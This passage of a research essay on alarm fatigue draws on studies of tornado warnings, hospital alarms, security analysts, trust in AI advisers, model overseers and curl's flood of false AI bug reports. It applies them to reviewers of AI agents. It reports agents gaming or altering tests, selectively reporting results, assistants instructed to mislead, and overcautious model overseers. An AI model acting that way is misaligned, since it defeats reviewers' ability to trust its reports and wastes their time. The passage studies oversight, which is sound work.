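Most of these false positives, however, were what the researchers call benign triggers. The software had correctly detected the activity it was looking for, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. For example, an alarm might correctly flag the copying of thousands of files at midnight when the cause is a scheduled backup. Analysts recognised such cases using detailed knowledge of the organisation, much of it unwritten.

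Gaming flags can have the same problem, as when a monitor flags an agent for openly correcting a faulty test. A reviewer who knows the project could clear such a flag quickly, while a newcomer might have to investigate for an hour or guess. Experience with false alarms could therefore make reviewers better at recognising them, if they learn why each alarm was false.

The interviews show how analysts think about alarms, but not how many real attacks they dismiss. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who suppress whole categories of alert, which suggests that some miss attacks. To count the missed attacks, researchers would need to know which dismissed alarms were real, but an organisation may never discover a successful intrusion.

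### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. After adjusting for other factors, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

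They also estimated that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. Issuing warnings more readily would therefore do little to reduce casualties, because the additional false alarms would cancel the benefit.

Survey results are less consistent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people would protect themselves. Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter.

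In both surveys, people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate did not match the actual rate in their county. This makes it harder to explain Simmons and Sutter's result as a deliberate loss of trust. People may respond to the false alarms they experience without being able to estimate how frequent they are, much as participants in LeClerc's experiment reported levels of trust that did not match their actions. Alternatively, areas with many false alarms may have some other characteristic that makes tornadoes deadlier and that Simmons and Sutter did not fully adjust for.

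The studies also measured different things. Casualties depend on what people do during a tornado, but also on their houses and on luck. Surveys measure behaviour more directly, but people may misremember what they did or overstate how cautious they would be. The casualty study gives serious reason to think that false alarms can make the public miss real dangers, but the surveys leave considerable doubt about how this happens.

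### When people keep responding to true alarms

The controllers and the nurses differed most clearly in how much they could find out without the alarm. Nurses who were out of the room got a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor".

| Person | Evidence besides the alarm | How they can check | What they usually learn afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse outside the room | Very little | Walk to the room, perhaps leaving another patient | The patient did not need help |
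| Air traffic controller | Radar, flight plans and pilots' reports | Look at the display or call a pilot | Whether the aircraft stayed apart |
| Security analyst | Computer logs and knowledge of the organisation | Investigate by hand | Whether the activity was legitimate, unless an attack stays hidden |
| Person under a tornado warning | Weather reports and what they can see | Look for more information, which may use up time to shelter | No tornado came |

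A reviewer of AI output who understands the code and can run separate tests is more like the controller, while one who sees only a summary and a score is more like the nurse. The separate evidence also has to be outside the agent's control, because rerunning tests that the agent has altered does not give the reviewer an independent view.

The effort of checking probably matters too. A controller can look at two aircraft without leaving the desk, while a nurse may have to leave one patient to check on another. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that people checked fewer alarms when they had an extra task. People reviewing AI findings may therefore behave more like busy nurses than controllers if each check takes hours, even when they have all the evidence they need.

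High stakes do not seem to be enough to prevent slow responses. Lives were at risk in hospitals and during tornadoes, as they were in air traffic control. High stakes may persuade people to check more alarms, but a nurse with several patients still has to choose which alarm to check first. Similarly, telling AI reviewers that a missed security hole would be disastrous might do little if they have 50 reports to read that day.

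*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waited half a minute would usually find that the alarm had stopped, and might learn to wait every time. Controllers also learned that they could often wait, but they could see whether the danger was growing.

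These comparisons suggest that a cry-wolf effect is least likely when people have good evidence of their own, can check alarms quickly and soon learn what happened. They do not prove it, because the four groups also differ in many other ways, including training, staffing and the share of alarms that are true. To measure the effect of any of these three conditions, researchers would need to change that condition alone within a single workplace.

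### Why records undercount ignored true alarms

An ignored true alarm usually enters the records only if someone is harmed or raises the problem again. If a nurse ignores a true alarm and the patient recovers unaided, the miss may go unrecorded. A software maintainer who dismisses a genuine bug report may learn of the mistake only when an attacker exploits the bug or someone else reports it.

Harm strongly affects what hospitals report. The Joint Commission received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. According to ECRI (2013), 80 of these patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function and the other five needed extra care or a longer stay. Staff must have ignored many more true alarms without causing harm, but none of those cases are in the 98 reports. ECRI adds that hospitals underreport even the harmful events.

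A count of recorded misses can therefore be a poor guide to how often people miss things. Suppose one team of AI reviewers dismisses 100 genuine findings in a year and another dismisses 20. If 2% of the first team's misses and 10% of the second's are discovered, each team will record two misses, even though the first missed five times as many genuine findings.

Accident investigations and random samples can give very different impressions. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that none of the 1,573 conflict alerts they sampled ended in an operational error, such as aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. But US accident investigators identified 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers missed a conflict or low-altitude alert or did not act properly on it.

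Both findings can be correct. Finding no errors among 1,573 alerts is consistent with an error rate as high as about one in 500. With enough alerts, even a much lower rate would produce several accidents. Investigators who start from accidents will find these cases, but not the many similar alerts that controllers ignored safely. They can therefore establish that ignoring an alert is sometimes disastrous, but not how often, or whether false alerts were the cause. Allendoerfer and colleagues thought that desensitisation might have contributed to the 11 accidents, but they based this on research in other fields.

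The best field studies avoid part of this problem by judging alarms regardless of how people responded. Wickens and colleagues used radar tracks to classify ignored alerts as true or false, and Bonafide and colleagues' reviewers used video to look for alarms that staff should have acted on but did not. An organisation that logs dismissed AI findings could similarly investigate a random sample of them. The sample would need to be large if genuine findings are rare. If 1% of the dismissed findings were genuine, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 would still have a 5% chance.

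## Experiments on people and models reviewing AI output

No published experiment seems to have varied how often an AI system games its tasks and then counted the genuine findings that its reviewers missed. Deshpande and colleagues had three software engineers judge coding transcripts, many of them gamed, but did so to check the dataset, not to see whether the engineers grew stricter. The closest experiments vary how often an AI adviser is wrong and measure how much people keep relying on it. In these experiments, people sometimes trust the AI too much and sometimes reject it too much, and the outcome depends heavily on whether they find out that the AI was wrong.

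### Losing confidence after errors

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people who had to choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the algorithm at work were especially likely to avoid it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. If reviewers react to AI agents in the same way, a few visible failures could reduce their trust in an agent more than is warranted.

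More recent results are milder. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 whenever it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

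Those bids fell much less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a difference of 20 cents. Actual bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants seem to have been wary of the tool from the start and not very responsive to its errors, but they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own ability. Failures on easy diagrams did not clearly lower bids more than failures on hard ones (average bids were $0.23 and $0.25). The bids also measure only willingness to use the tool, not whether participants would reject a correct result from it.

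In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) directly measured rejection of AI answers. Doctors diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms, and laypeople answered 30 science questions. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and decided whether to switch. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors' AI was right about 71% of the time.

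The analysis covered only cases in which the doctor and the AI had disagreed. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. A shift in doctors' criterion for accepting the AI's diagnoses would produce this pattern.

The experiment does not prove that low trust caused the misses, because it did not assign the doctors' levels of trust. A stubborn doctor might both rate the AI low and rarely change a diagnosis. But in a follow-up with random assignment, explaining the AI's answer when trust was low reduced wrongful rejections, so some of the doubters could evidently be persuaded.

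People also often reject good advice for reasons unrelated to an AI's record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct algorithmic advice about 45% of the time, and did so more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The paper counts any failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, so the figure includes people who preferred their own answer. A high miss rate is therefore weak evidence about the effect of past errors unless a comparison group saw a different record.

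### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each one, the student learned the correct answer.

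In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question the student felt unsure about. The students had been wrong about half the time, so the model was now right about half the time, whatever its record. The table shows how often students adopted its answer. The paper does not report every figure in the last two columns, but the missing ones can be calculated, at least roughly, from its counts.

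| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Final answers accepted | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 87% | 71% |
| Always wrong | 61% | Roughly half | About three quarters |

This experiment comes closest to directly testing the worry about missed findings, and its result fits that worry. Students dismissed about 6% of correct answers from an assistant that had always been right, but roughly half of those from one that had always been wrong. Each percentage comes from only about 20 students, so both are very uncertain.

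It was reasonable for students to reject the always-wrong assistant's advice, because on a two-option question, someone who knew only its record should choose the opposite of whatever it recommends. The students' larger mistake was to trust too much. They still accepted most of that assistant's wrong answers, and they accepted 80% of the final answers from the assistant that had been right half the time, which is no better than chance. Across all three groups, 51% of students had the final question right before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

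Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how often students accepted its answers. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 other students but did not tell them the correct answers. The students accepted 90% of final answers from the always-right assistant, 88% from the half-right one and 89% from the always-wrong one.

A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It also made persuasion harder by ending with a question that the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Among students who chatted with the assistant and got feedback, the assistant talked 67% out of their correct answer if it had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Because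 the assistant's final answer was never correct, this experiment shows how a bad record protects people from accepting wrong answers, but not how many correct answers it makes them reject.

The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with human ones, and partly supports the older finding that people are harder on algorithms. With feedback, people accepted 90% of final answers from an AI that had always been right and 55% from one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a mixed record reduced acceptance much more for the AI. But people trusted the AI far more to begin with, and even after a mixed record they accepted its answers at least as often as a human's.

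Reviewers of AI output usually learn about gaming from a monitor, a colleague or a later failure. If their team rarely detects gaming, they will probably stay too trusting, like the students who never learned the answers. Frequent detection gives reviewers the kind of feedback that made students reject correct answers, so better detection could lead them to accept fewer false findings but also reject more genuine ones.

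### When checking increases confidence

People can also trust an AI's wrong answer more after checking it. For *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to judge answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The 48 two-option questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. For each question, participants read the model's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online.

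After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers. They chose the right answer about 74% of the time. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer unread would have done just as well. When participants found no evidence against the model's answer, they often took that as support for it. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer was correct.

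Everyone in this experiment heard the same description of the model's reliability, so the experiment cannot show how much that description affected the results. Participants who had heard that the model often cheats might have read the same web pages more critically. They might also have rejected more of the correct answers, since they knew little about most of the subjects and could not easily verify anything.

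Reviewers' own knowledge probably affects whether they miss genuine findings or accept false ones. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were surer of their original answer were harder to persuade. The doctors had their own diagnosis to fall back on, while most of the freelancers could do little more than guess about surgery or Lojban. Similarly, a programmer who thinks a piece of code is sound can reject an agent's warning, but a manager who asks an agent for a market forecast may have no other forecast to use. Misses are probably most common among confident experts who have seen an agent fail, and false acceptances among people who know little about the subject and get no feedback. An organisation could have both problems, and its overall acceptance rate might still look normal.

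A reviewer who doubts an AI's answer can check it instead of rejecting it outright. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of people who use AI systems that sometimes give false answers. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measure reliance, but few measure the other two, so it is often unclear whether people who rejected an answer had checked it first. One intervention they describe made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Such general scepticism could lead reviewers to miss genuine findings without making them less likely to accept false ones.

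### Models that reject correct work

Language models increasingly review the work of other models, and they can be too strict even if they have never encountered gaming. Chen and colleagues found that five model overseers became stricter when they saw longer accounts of an assistant's reasoning. They analysed 4,551 judgments across 19 tasks. In each task, a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidate restaurants, extracts from customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, which either met every criterion or failed exactly one. If there was an error, the extracts always included one that revealed it.

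The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied the assistant's account of its work. Each overseer judged every task at four levels of detail: no account, a four-step summary, a walk through each criterion, and a longer version that also claimed the assistant had double-checked one particular criterion. That claim was false whenever the recommendation violated that criterion. The researchers also varied whether each review extract named the restaurant it described.

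Chen and colleagues treat "reject" as the positive response, so an overseer scores a "hit" by rejecting a wrong recommendation and a "false alarm" by rejecting a correct one. Their false alarms therefore correspond to missed genuine findings. The table shows these wrongful rejections for the three models that changed most.

| Overseer | Correct work rejected: no account | Correct work rejected: fullest account | Fullest account, with evidence labelled |
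| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. With unlabelled evidence, one's rejection rate for correct work rose from 22% to 30%, and the other's from 26% to 37%. Both come from Anthropic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their capability from the effect of the company's training methods.

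The extra strictness caught almost no additional errors, since the overseers already caught nearly all of them. As the accounts grew longer, the overseers' sensitivity with unlabelled evidence stayed about the same, with a d-prime between 2.25 and 2.68. Chen and colleagues calculate that moving from no account to a detailed one would be worthwhile only if accepting an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work.

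The overseers were strict even when they saw no account. With no account and unlabelled evidence, they accepted only 1.4% of the wrong recommendations but rejected 39% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity (d-prime) was 2.42. Half of the recommendations were correct, so if both errors matter equally, an ideal reviewer with the same sensitivity would make each kind of error about 11% of the time. The instructions may have contributed to the overseers' strictness, because they warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told the overseers to verify its claims.

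Much of the wrongful rejection came from how the researchers presented the evidence. When the extracts were unlabelled, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting correct work were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that reason, but the three susceptible models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer, sometimes because no review confirmed that the restaurant met a criterion. The freelancers made the opposite mistake by treating a lack of contradiction as confirmation.

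Longer arguments also seem to affect people and models differently. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 42% of students abandoned a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare recommendation. The tasks given to people and models differ too much for a fair comparison, but a model reviewer may not make the same mistakes as the person it replaces. A model's stated confidence does not always reveal its mistakes either. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

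The experiment does not show how frequent gaming would affect a model reviewer. Every error was also detectable from the visible evidence, whereas a gamed output may hide its flaw. A persuasive account might mislead an overseer more when the overseer cannot see the flaw.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing how models respond to a bad record. The researchers gave seven models 324 scenarios about working with an unreliable partner. Each scenario involved three consecutive decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner or pay for a backup. The scenarios stated all the odds and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios, while the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5%.

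Most of the models responded to evidence in the right direction but were often too cautious. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and, after a failure, to switch to a contract that rewarded good performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

Sonnet and Gemini also tested too much. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip an early test, Sonnet bought one 29 times and Gemini 26 times. In 17 of those scenarios, even a free test could not have reduced later costs, but Sonnet still bought one in 15. This caution wastes time and money but doesn't necessarily cause misses. However, a reviewer with a fixed amount of time who checks too many routine claims will have less time for the important ones.

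### Honest mistakes and deception

All these experiments concern wrong answers, but gaming may damage trust differently. A mistake is evidence that a model is bad at a certain kind of task, but a model that exploits one test may do the same whenever a check is weak, so a reviewer could reasonably suspect every success it reports. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for distinguishing unreliability from strategic deception, and points out that selective disclosure can mislead people even when every stated fact is true, as could happen if the payroll agent reported only that all forty tests passed.

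People may not notice by themselves whether an assistant's errors are accidental or deliberate. Jones and colleagues had instructed their assistant to mislead. They later asked students in the first experiment to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that its errors were accidental and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. Students with the always-wrong assistant gave average ratings of 5.7 and 5.9, respectively. If apparent intent does affect how far distrust spreads, it may do so mainly when people learn of that intent from a monitor, a colleague or the model's own notes.

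In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants received advice from a language model and later learned in a debriefing about the manipulative tactics it had used. Among the 250 who had not used a special interface that exposed such tactics, the average rating of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93, and intended reliance fell from 4.24 to 3.63. These results show that people rate advice lower once they know it was manipulative, but not whether ratings would have fallen less after an honest mistake, or whether people would go on to reject correct advice from the model.

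*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people's willingness to trust a chatbot's next answer depended on whether its mistake was a biased answer, a hallucination (invented information) or a factual error. None of these mistakes implies an intention to mislead, however.

There is a little evidence on who loses trust after an error. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their courses with a simulated human adviser, who in some versions missed an invalid choice. Either the adviser or an AI assistant always corrected the error before the schedule was final. Participants still trusted the adviser less, but they did not trust the AI more for catching the error. The human erred and the AI checked, so the comparison with AI oversight is loose. If the result holds with the roles reversed, catching an agent gaming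 its task will reduce reviewers' trust in the agent without much increasing their trust in the monitor that caught it. Reviewers may then be no more likely to believe the monitor when it clears the agent's next piece of work.

Researchers could directly test whether an AI's apparent intent affects reviewers' judgments by showing two groups the same wrong outputs. They would tell one group that the AI had made mistakes and the other that it had exploited the tests. Both groups would then judge the same new outputs, some of them genuine. If the second group dismissed more of the genuine ones, experiments on ordinary errors would underestimate how many findings reviewers miss when gaming is common.

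## What happened when AI security reports were mostly false

Since early 2024, people have used language models to look for security flaws in other people's software. For about two years, many of the resulting reports described flaws that did not exist, and maintainers, the programmers who look after a software project, had to decide which reports to believe. Their experience is the closest thing to a large natural test of whether frequent false claims make reviewers miss genuine ones.

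These false reports differ from specification gaming in important ways. A person chooses to send each one, often hoping for a bounty (a cash reward for finding a flaw). Most seem to have come from models that invented a flaw when asked for one. As far as anyone knows, no developer trained a model to get past the maintainers, so the reports did not adapt to the maintainers' checks as gamed outputs can adapt to a grader. Maintainers can also blame and ban the sender, whereas a company reviewing its own agents has no outside sender to blame. But reviewers face a similar problem in both cases, because the false reports looked convincing and took far longer to check than to write.

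### The record at curl

The best record comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and most operating systems. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, leads a security team of seven and writes publicly about its work. From 2019, curl paid for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that handles them for many organisations. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), the programme had found 81 genuine vulnerabilities and paid over $90,000 by July 2025.

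In a talk covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg estimated that one in six security reports to his project had once been real, but that this had fallen to one in 20 or 30. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the confirmed share was back to 15–16% and reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate.

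| Period | Reports arriving | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the flood | Less than half the 2025 rate | About one in six |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Start of 2026 | Not stated | One in 20 to 30 |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours | 15–16% |
| November 2026, one batch from an AI scanner | 45 at once | 11% |

The low point is based on few reports. Two a week for half a year is about 50, so a 5% rate means only two or three were genuine. In April 2026, more than one genuine report arrived every week.

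The recovery lasted into September 2026. Curl published ten vulnerabilities with its 2 September release. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) credits six of them to the AI system of the security company AISLE, which had sent curl 29 reports in late August. At least six of the 29 reports (about 21%) were therefore confirmed, though Fort was writing for AISLE, which sells the system. Another 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for the October release. In slides from early October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg noted that the share of "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports, remained low and that new findings tended to be less serious.

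The confirmed share is the percentage of reports that reviewers accepted, which may differ from the percentage that were genuine. If 8% of the reports in 2025 had been genuine and the team had missed three-eighths of those, the confirmed share would still have been 5%. The fall at curl could therefore be due to worse reports alone, or to worse reports plus some genuine ones that the team missed.

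### An invented flaw in HTTP/3

In May 2025, someone claimed to have found a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Brockmeier writes that the report looked credible. It included demonstration code, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes. But the function named in the report does not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake.

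Stenberg has not said how many hours he spent on the report, only that he wasted far too much time on it. In July 2025 he estimated that a report generally occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If one report in 20 is genuine, that is 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability, and some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

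Also in May 2025, Stenberg announced that curl would instantly ban anyone who submitted AI slop. He said the project had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Stenberg partly blamed inexperience for the time he lost on the HTTP/3 report, and he later learned to recognise AI-written reports. In his talk he listed the signs, including excessive politeness, perfect English and too many bullet points. These signs helped identify false reports only while nearly all AI-written reports were false, because they are evidence of how someone wrote a report, not of whether it is true. By October 2026, every report curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. A reviewer who still rejected reports for showing these signs would have rejected nearly all the genuine ones too.

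### Were genuine findings lost?

Signal detection theory predicts that a reviewer who can't check anything will miss a much larger share of genuine reports when the proportion that are genuine falls from one in six to one in 20. With a d-prime of 2 and equal stakes, the ideal reviewer would accept 58% of genuine reports when one in six is genuine and 32% when one in 20 is. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false acceptance, the figures are 91% and 75%.

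The curl team could check the security reports it received, and apparently kept doing so during the flood of AI reports. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (September 2025) describes how the team first responded to each report within an hour on average and quickly dismissed most of them. When a report seemed to have merit, the team questioned the reporter and ran any code that came with it.

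Stenberg's accounts include no case of the team dismissing a genuine vulnerability as slop in this period. This is weak evidence that the team missed none, since dismissed findings rarely come to light. The evidence is somewhat stronger for curl than for most projects, because many people have since scanned the same code with better AI tools and would have had a fair chance of finding any flaw the team wrongly dismissed in 2025. Stenberg says curl publishes invalid reports as well as valid ones, so independent experts could re-examine a sample of the 2025 dismissals, but no one seems to have done so.

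The clearest case of a raised criterion comes from a maintainer of Node.js, software that runs JavaScript outside the browser. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), published in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, the maintainer describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and says "My threshold is WAY higher than it used to be." The maintainer had accepted reports too readily in the past, suffered for it, and would now rather push back too hard than let another false positive through.

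Reviewers who learn mainly from false acceptances can set their criterion for accepting reports too high. However, the newsletter does not mention any genuine vulnerability that the maintainer dismissed, and it describes the maintainer checking reports more as well as doubting them more. The maintainer works through reports with an AI agent and repeatedly challenges its conclusions. This usually ends in a long explanation of why the report is invalid, but occasionally the agent convinces the maintainer that the flaw is real.

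The maintainer also pays much more attention after realising that they are dealing with a human. That may be sensible if people who write their own reports have usually checked their claims, but it puts genuine findings that an agent submits without human help at a disadvantage.

Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once because of a flood of AI-generated claims, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. The limit initially blocked five reports from Bynario, a seven-person security firm. Apple has since contacted the firm. In the headline, a macOS exploit worth $200,000 "got lost in the noise", but the article does not describe anyone at Apple reading the report and disbelieving it.

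AI seems to have helped find the flaws. In 2026, Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks, after reporting eight to Apple the year before. One of them let someone with limited remote access to a Mac read protected files and eventually take full control of the machine.

False AI reports delayed genuine AI-assisted ones at Apple because of a limit on the number of reports, not because reviewers distrusted them. Changing how Apple's staff judge evidence would not have prevented the delay, because the genuine reports had not reached them. Such limits can still be worthwhile, and are one of several ways to control what reaches a reviewer.

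Google went further by closing its reward programme for flaws in its own open-source software to new reports of product vulnerabilities after 1 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Google said the "vast majority" of submissions were invalid. It made exceptions for particularly dangerous flaws and for supply-chain flaws, which can affect many other programs, and it pointed researchers to its other reward programmes. It plans to announce the programme's future in early 2027.

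Google's exceptions amount to a lower criterion for findings that would be critical if true, as the theory recommends. The loss from the pause will be hard to measure. A researcher who stops looking for flaws because nobody will pay submits no report for Google to dismiss, so the loss would not appear even in a perfect record of Google's decisions.

### Code changes that maintainers labelled slop

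There is more evidence about pull requests, which are code changes that outsiders propose and a project's maintainers accept or reject. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software code. They looked for pull requests whose title or label called them slop or something similar. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

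The study includes only AI-written pull requests that maintainers had already labelled slop. Maintainers closed 98% of these without merging them, half of them within about six and a half hours. In a large sample from before AI coding tools, maintainers merged about 85% of pull requests. Because the study's sample is so selective, we can infer little from this comparison about how AI-written changes fare in general.

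The three researchers also read the discussions and sorted the maintainers' reasons into categories. The table groups those categories by what the maintainer was judging. A pull request can count more than once if the maintainer gave several reasons.

| What the maintainer objected to | Times given | Most common examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change itself | 669 | It made no sense, had no value, duplicated other work or lacked testing |
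| A broken project rule | 257 | It violated the AI policy or contribution guidelines |
| Signs of AI, or AI on principle | 133 | "Looks AI to me" |
| The sender | 102 | A suspicious account, or no reply to questions |
| No reason given | 439 | |

More than half of the stated reasons were therefore about the content of the change. About a fifth concerned the sender or the apparent use of AI and did not mention the change's quality. Rule violations could belong to either group, since some AI policies also concern where a change came from. For example, one project does not allow first-time contributors to use generative AI.

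The 439 cases without a stated reason could change the overall result in either direction. All but 100 of them come from two projects, which supply about 42% of the whole sample. Raskin and colleagues think silence could reflect fatigue, but they also suggest that some maintainers may have a policy of not replying to slop. They warn that the stated reasons may be rationalisations, since a maintainer who rejects a change because it looks AI-generated may prefer to cite a failed test.

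The study cannot show how many good changes maintainers rejected, because nobody independently assessed the code. Only 4.1% of contributors protested, but someone who sends dozens of automated changes may not care about losing one. Some of the pull requests labeled as slop seem to have been useful. Maintainers merged 11 of them and closed 12 others after putting all or part of their changes into another pull request.

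Judging by sender can be reasonable when time is short. A new account that opens many pull requests in a few hours is probably not testing them. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 people in which maintainers said they check AI-assisted code mainly by trusting contributors they know or by reading it themselves. But a rule based on the sender also discards a newcomer's correct work, however strong the evidence for it, because the reviewer relies on the base rate for that kind of sender and ignores the information in the output.

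### Why curl did not stop reading

The main evidence against the worry about missed findings is that the curl team kept finding genuine flaws through AI-written reports, and credited those reports. In October 2026, after some people urged him to ignore anything involving AI, Stenberg replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave curl's users vulnerable. He said the reports were now typically accurate, and invented ones had practically disappeared since the spring. The team also has a reputation to protect, and some members sell support to companies that expect a secure product.

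Curl's decisions to dismiss reports are also subject to an outside check. Serious vulnerabilities receive a public identifier called a CVE, which curl can issue for its own flaws. If curl refuses to issue one for an actual vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body can issue it. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) gives this as a reason why curl cannot dismiss every low-severity flaw. Most reviewers of AI output inside a company face no similar check, so they may find it easier to dismiss a finding without being challenged.

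The strongest example is a flaw in how curl uploads data, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of the worst in curl for a long time. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's new scanning service, OSS Scanner, and reported it on 15 September 2026. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Nothing in this response suggests that past slop had made the team reluctant to believe AI-assisted reports.

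The report was also easy to believe because it came from a known company and included a complete environment in which the team could reproduce the attack. We can therefore learn little from it about what happens to correct reports with weaker evidence. Those may be getting rarer, since Stenberg notes that AI tools now often produce a working demonstration, which used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability.

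### Good reports and a higher bar

Better reports did not make the reviewers' work easier. In May 2026, curl received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In one week of October, about ten arrived a day.

As part of its response, the team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. Stenberg (2026) says that he ignored the one report emailed to him during the break. He did not yet know whether the break had exposed users to attack, but said he would be surprised if it had. The team paused its assessments again just before the September release, and he wrote in his newsletter of 5 September 2026 that the queue already contained some true vulnerabilities. These delays came after the slop reports had stopped, and they fit the earlier calculation in which limited time, more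 than distrust, keeps genuine findings from being accepted.

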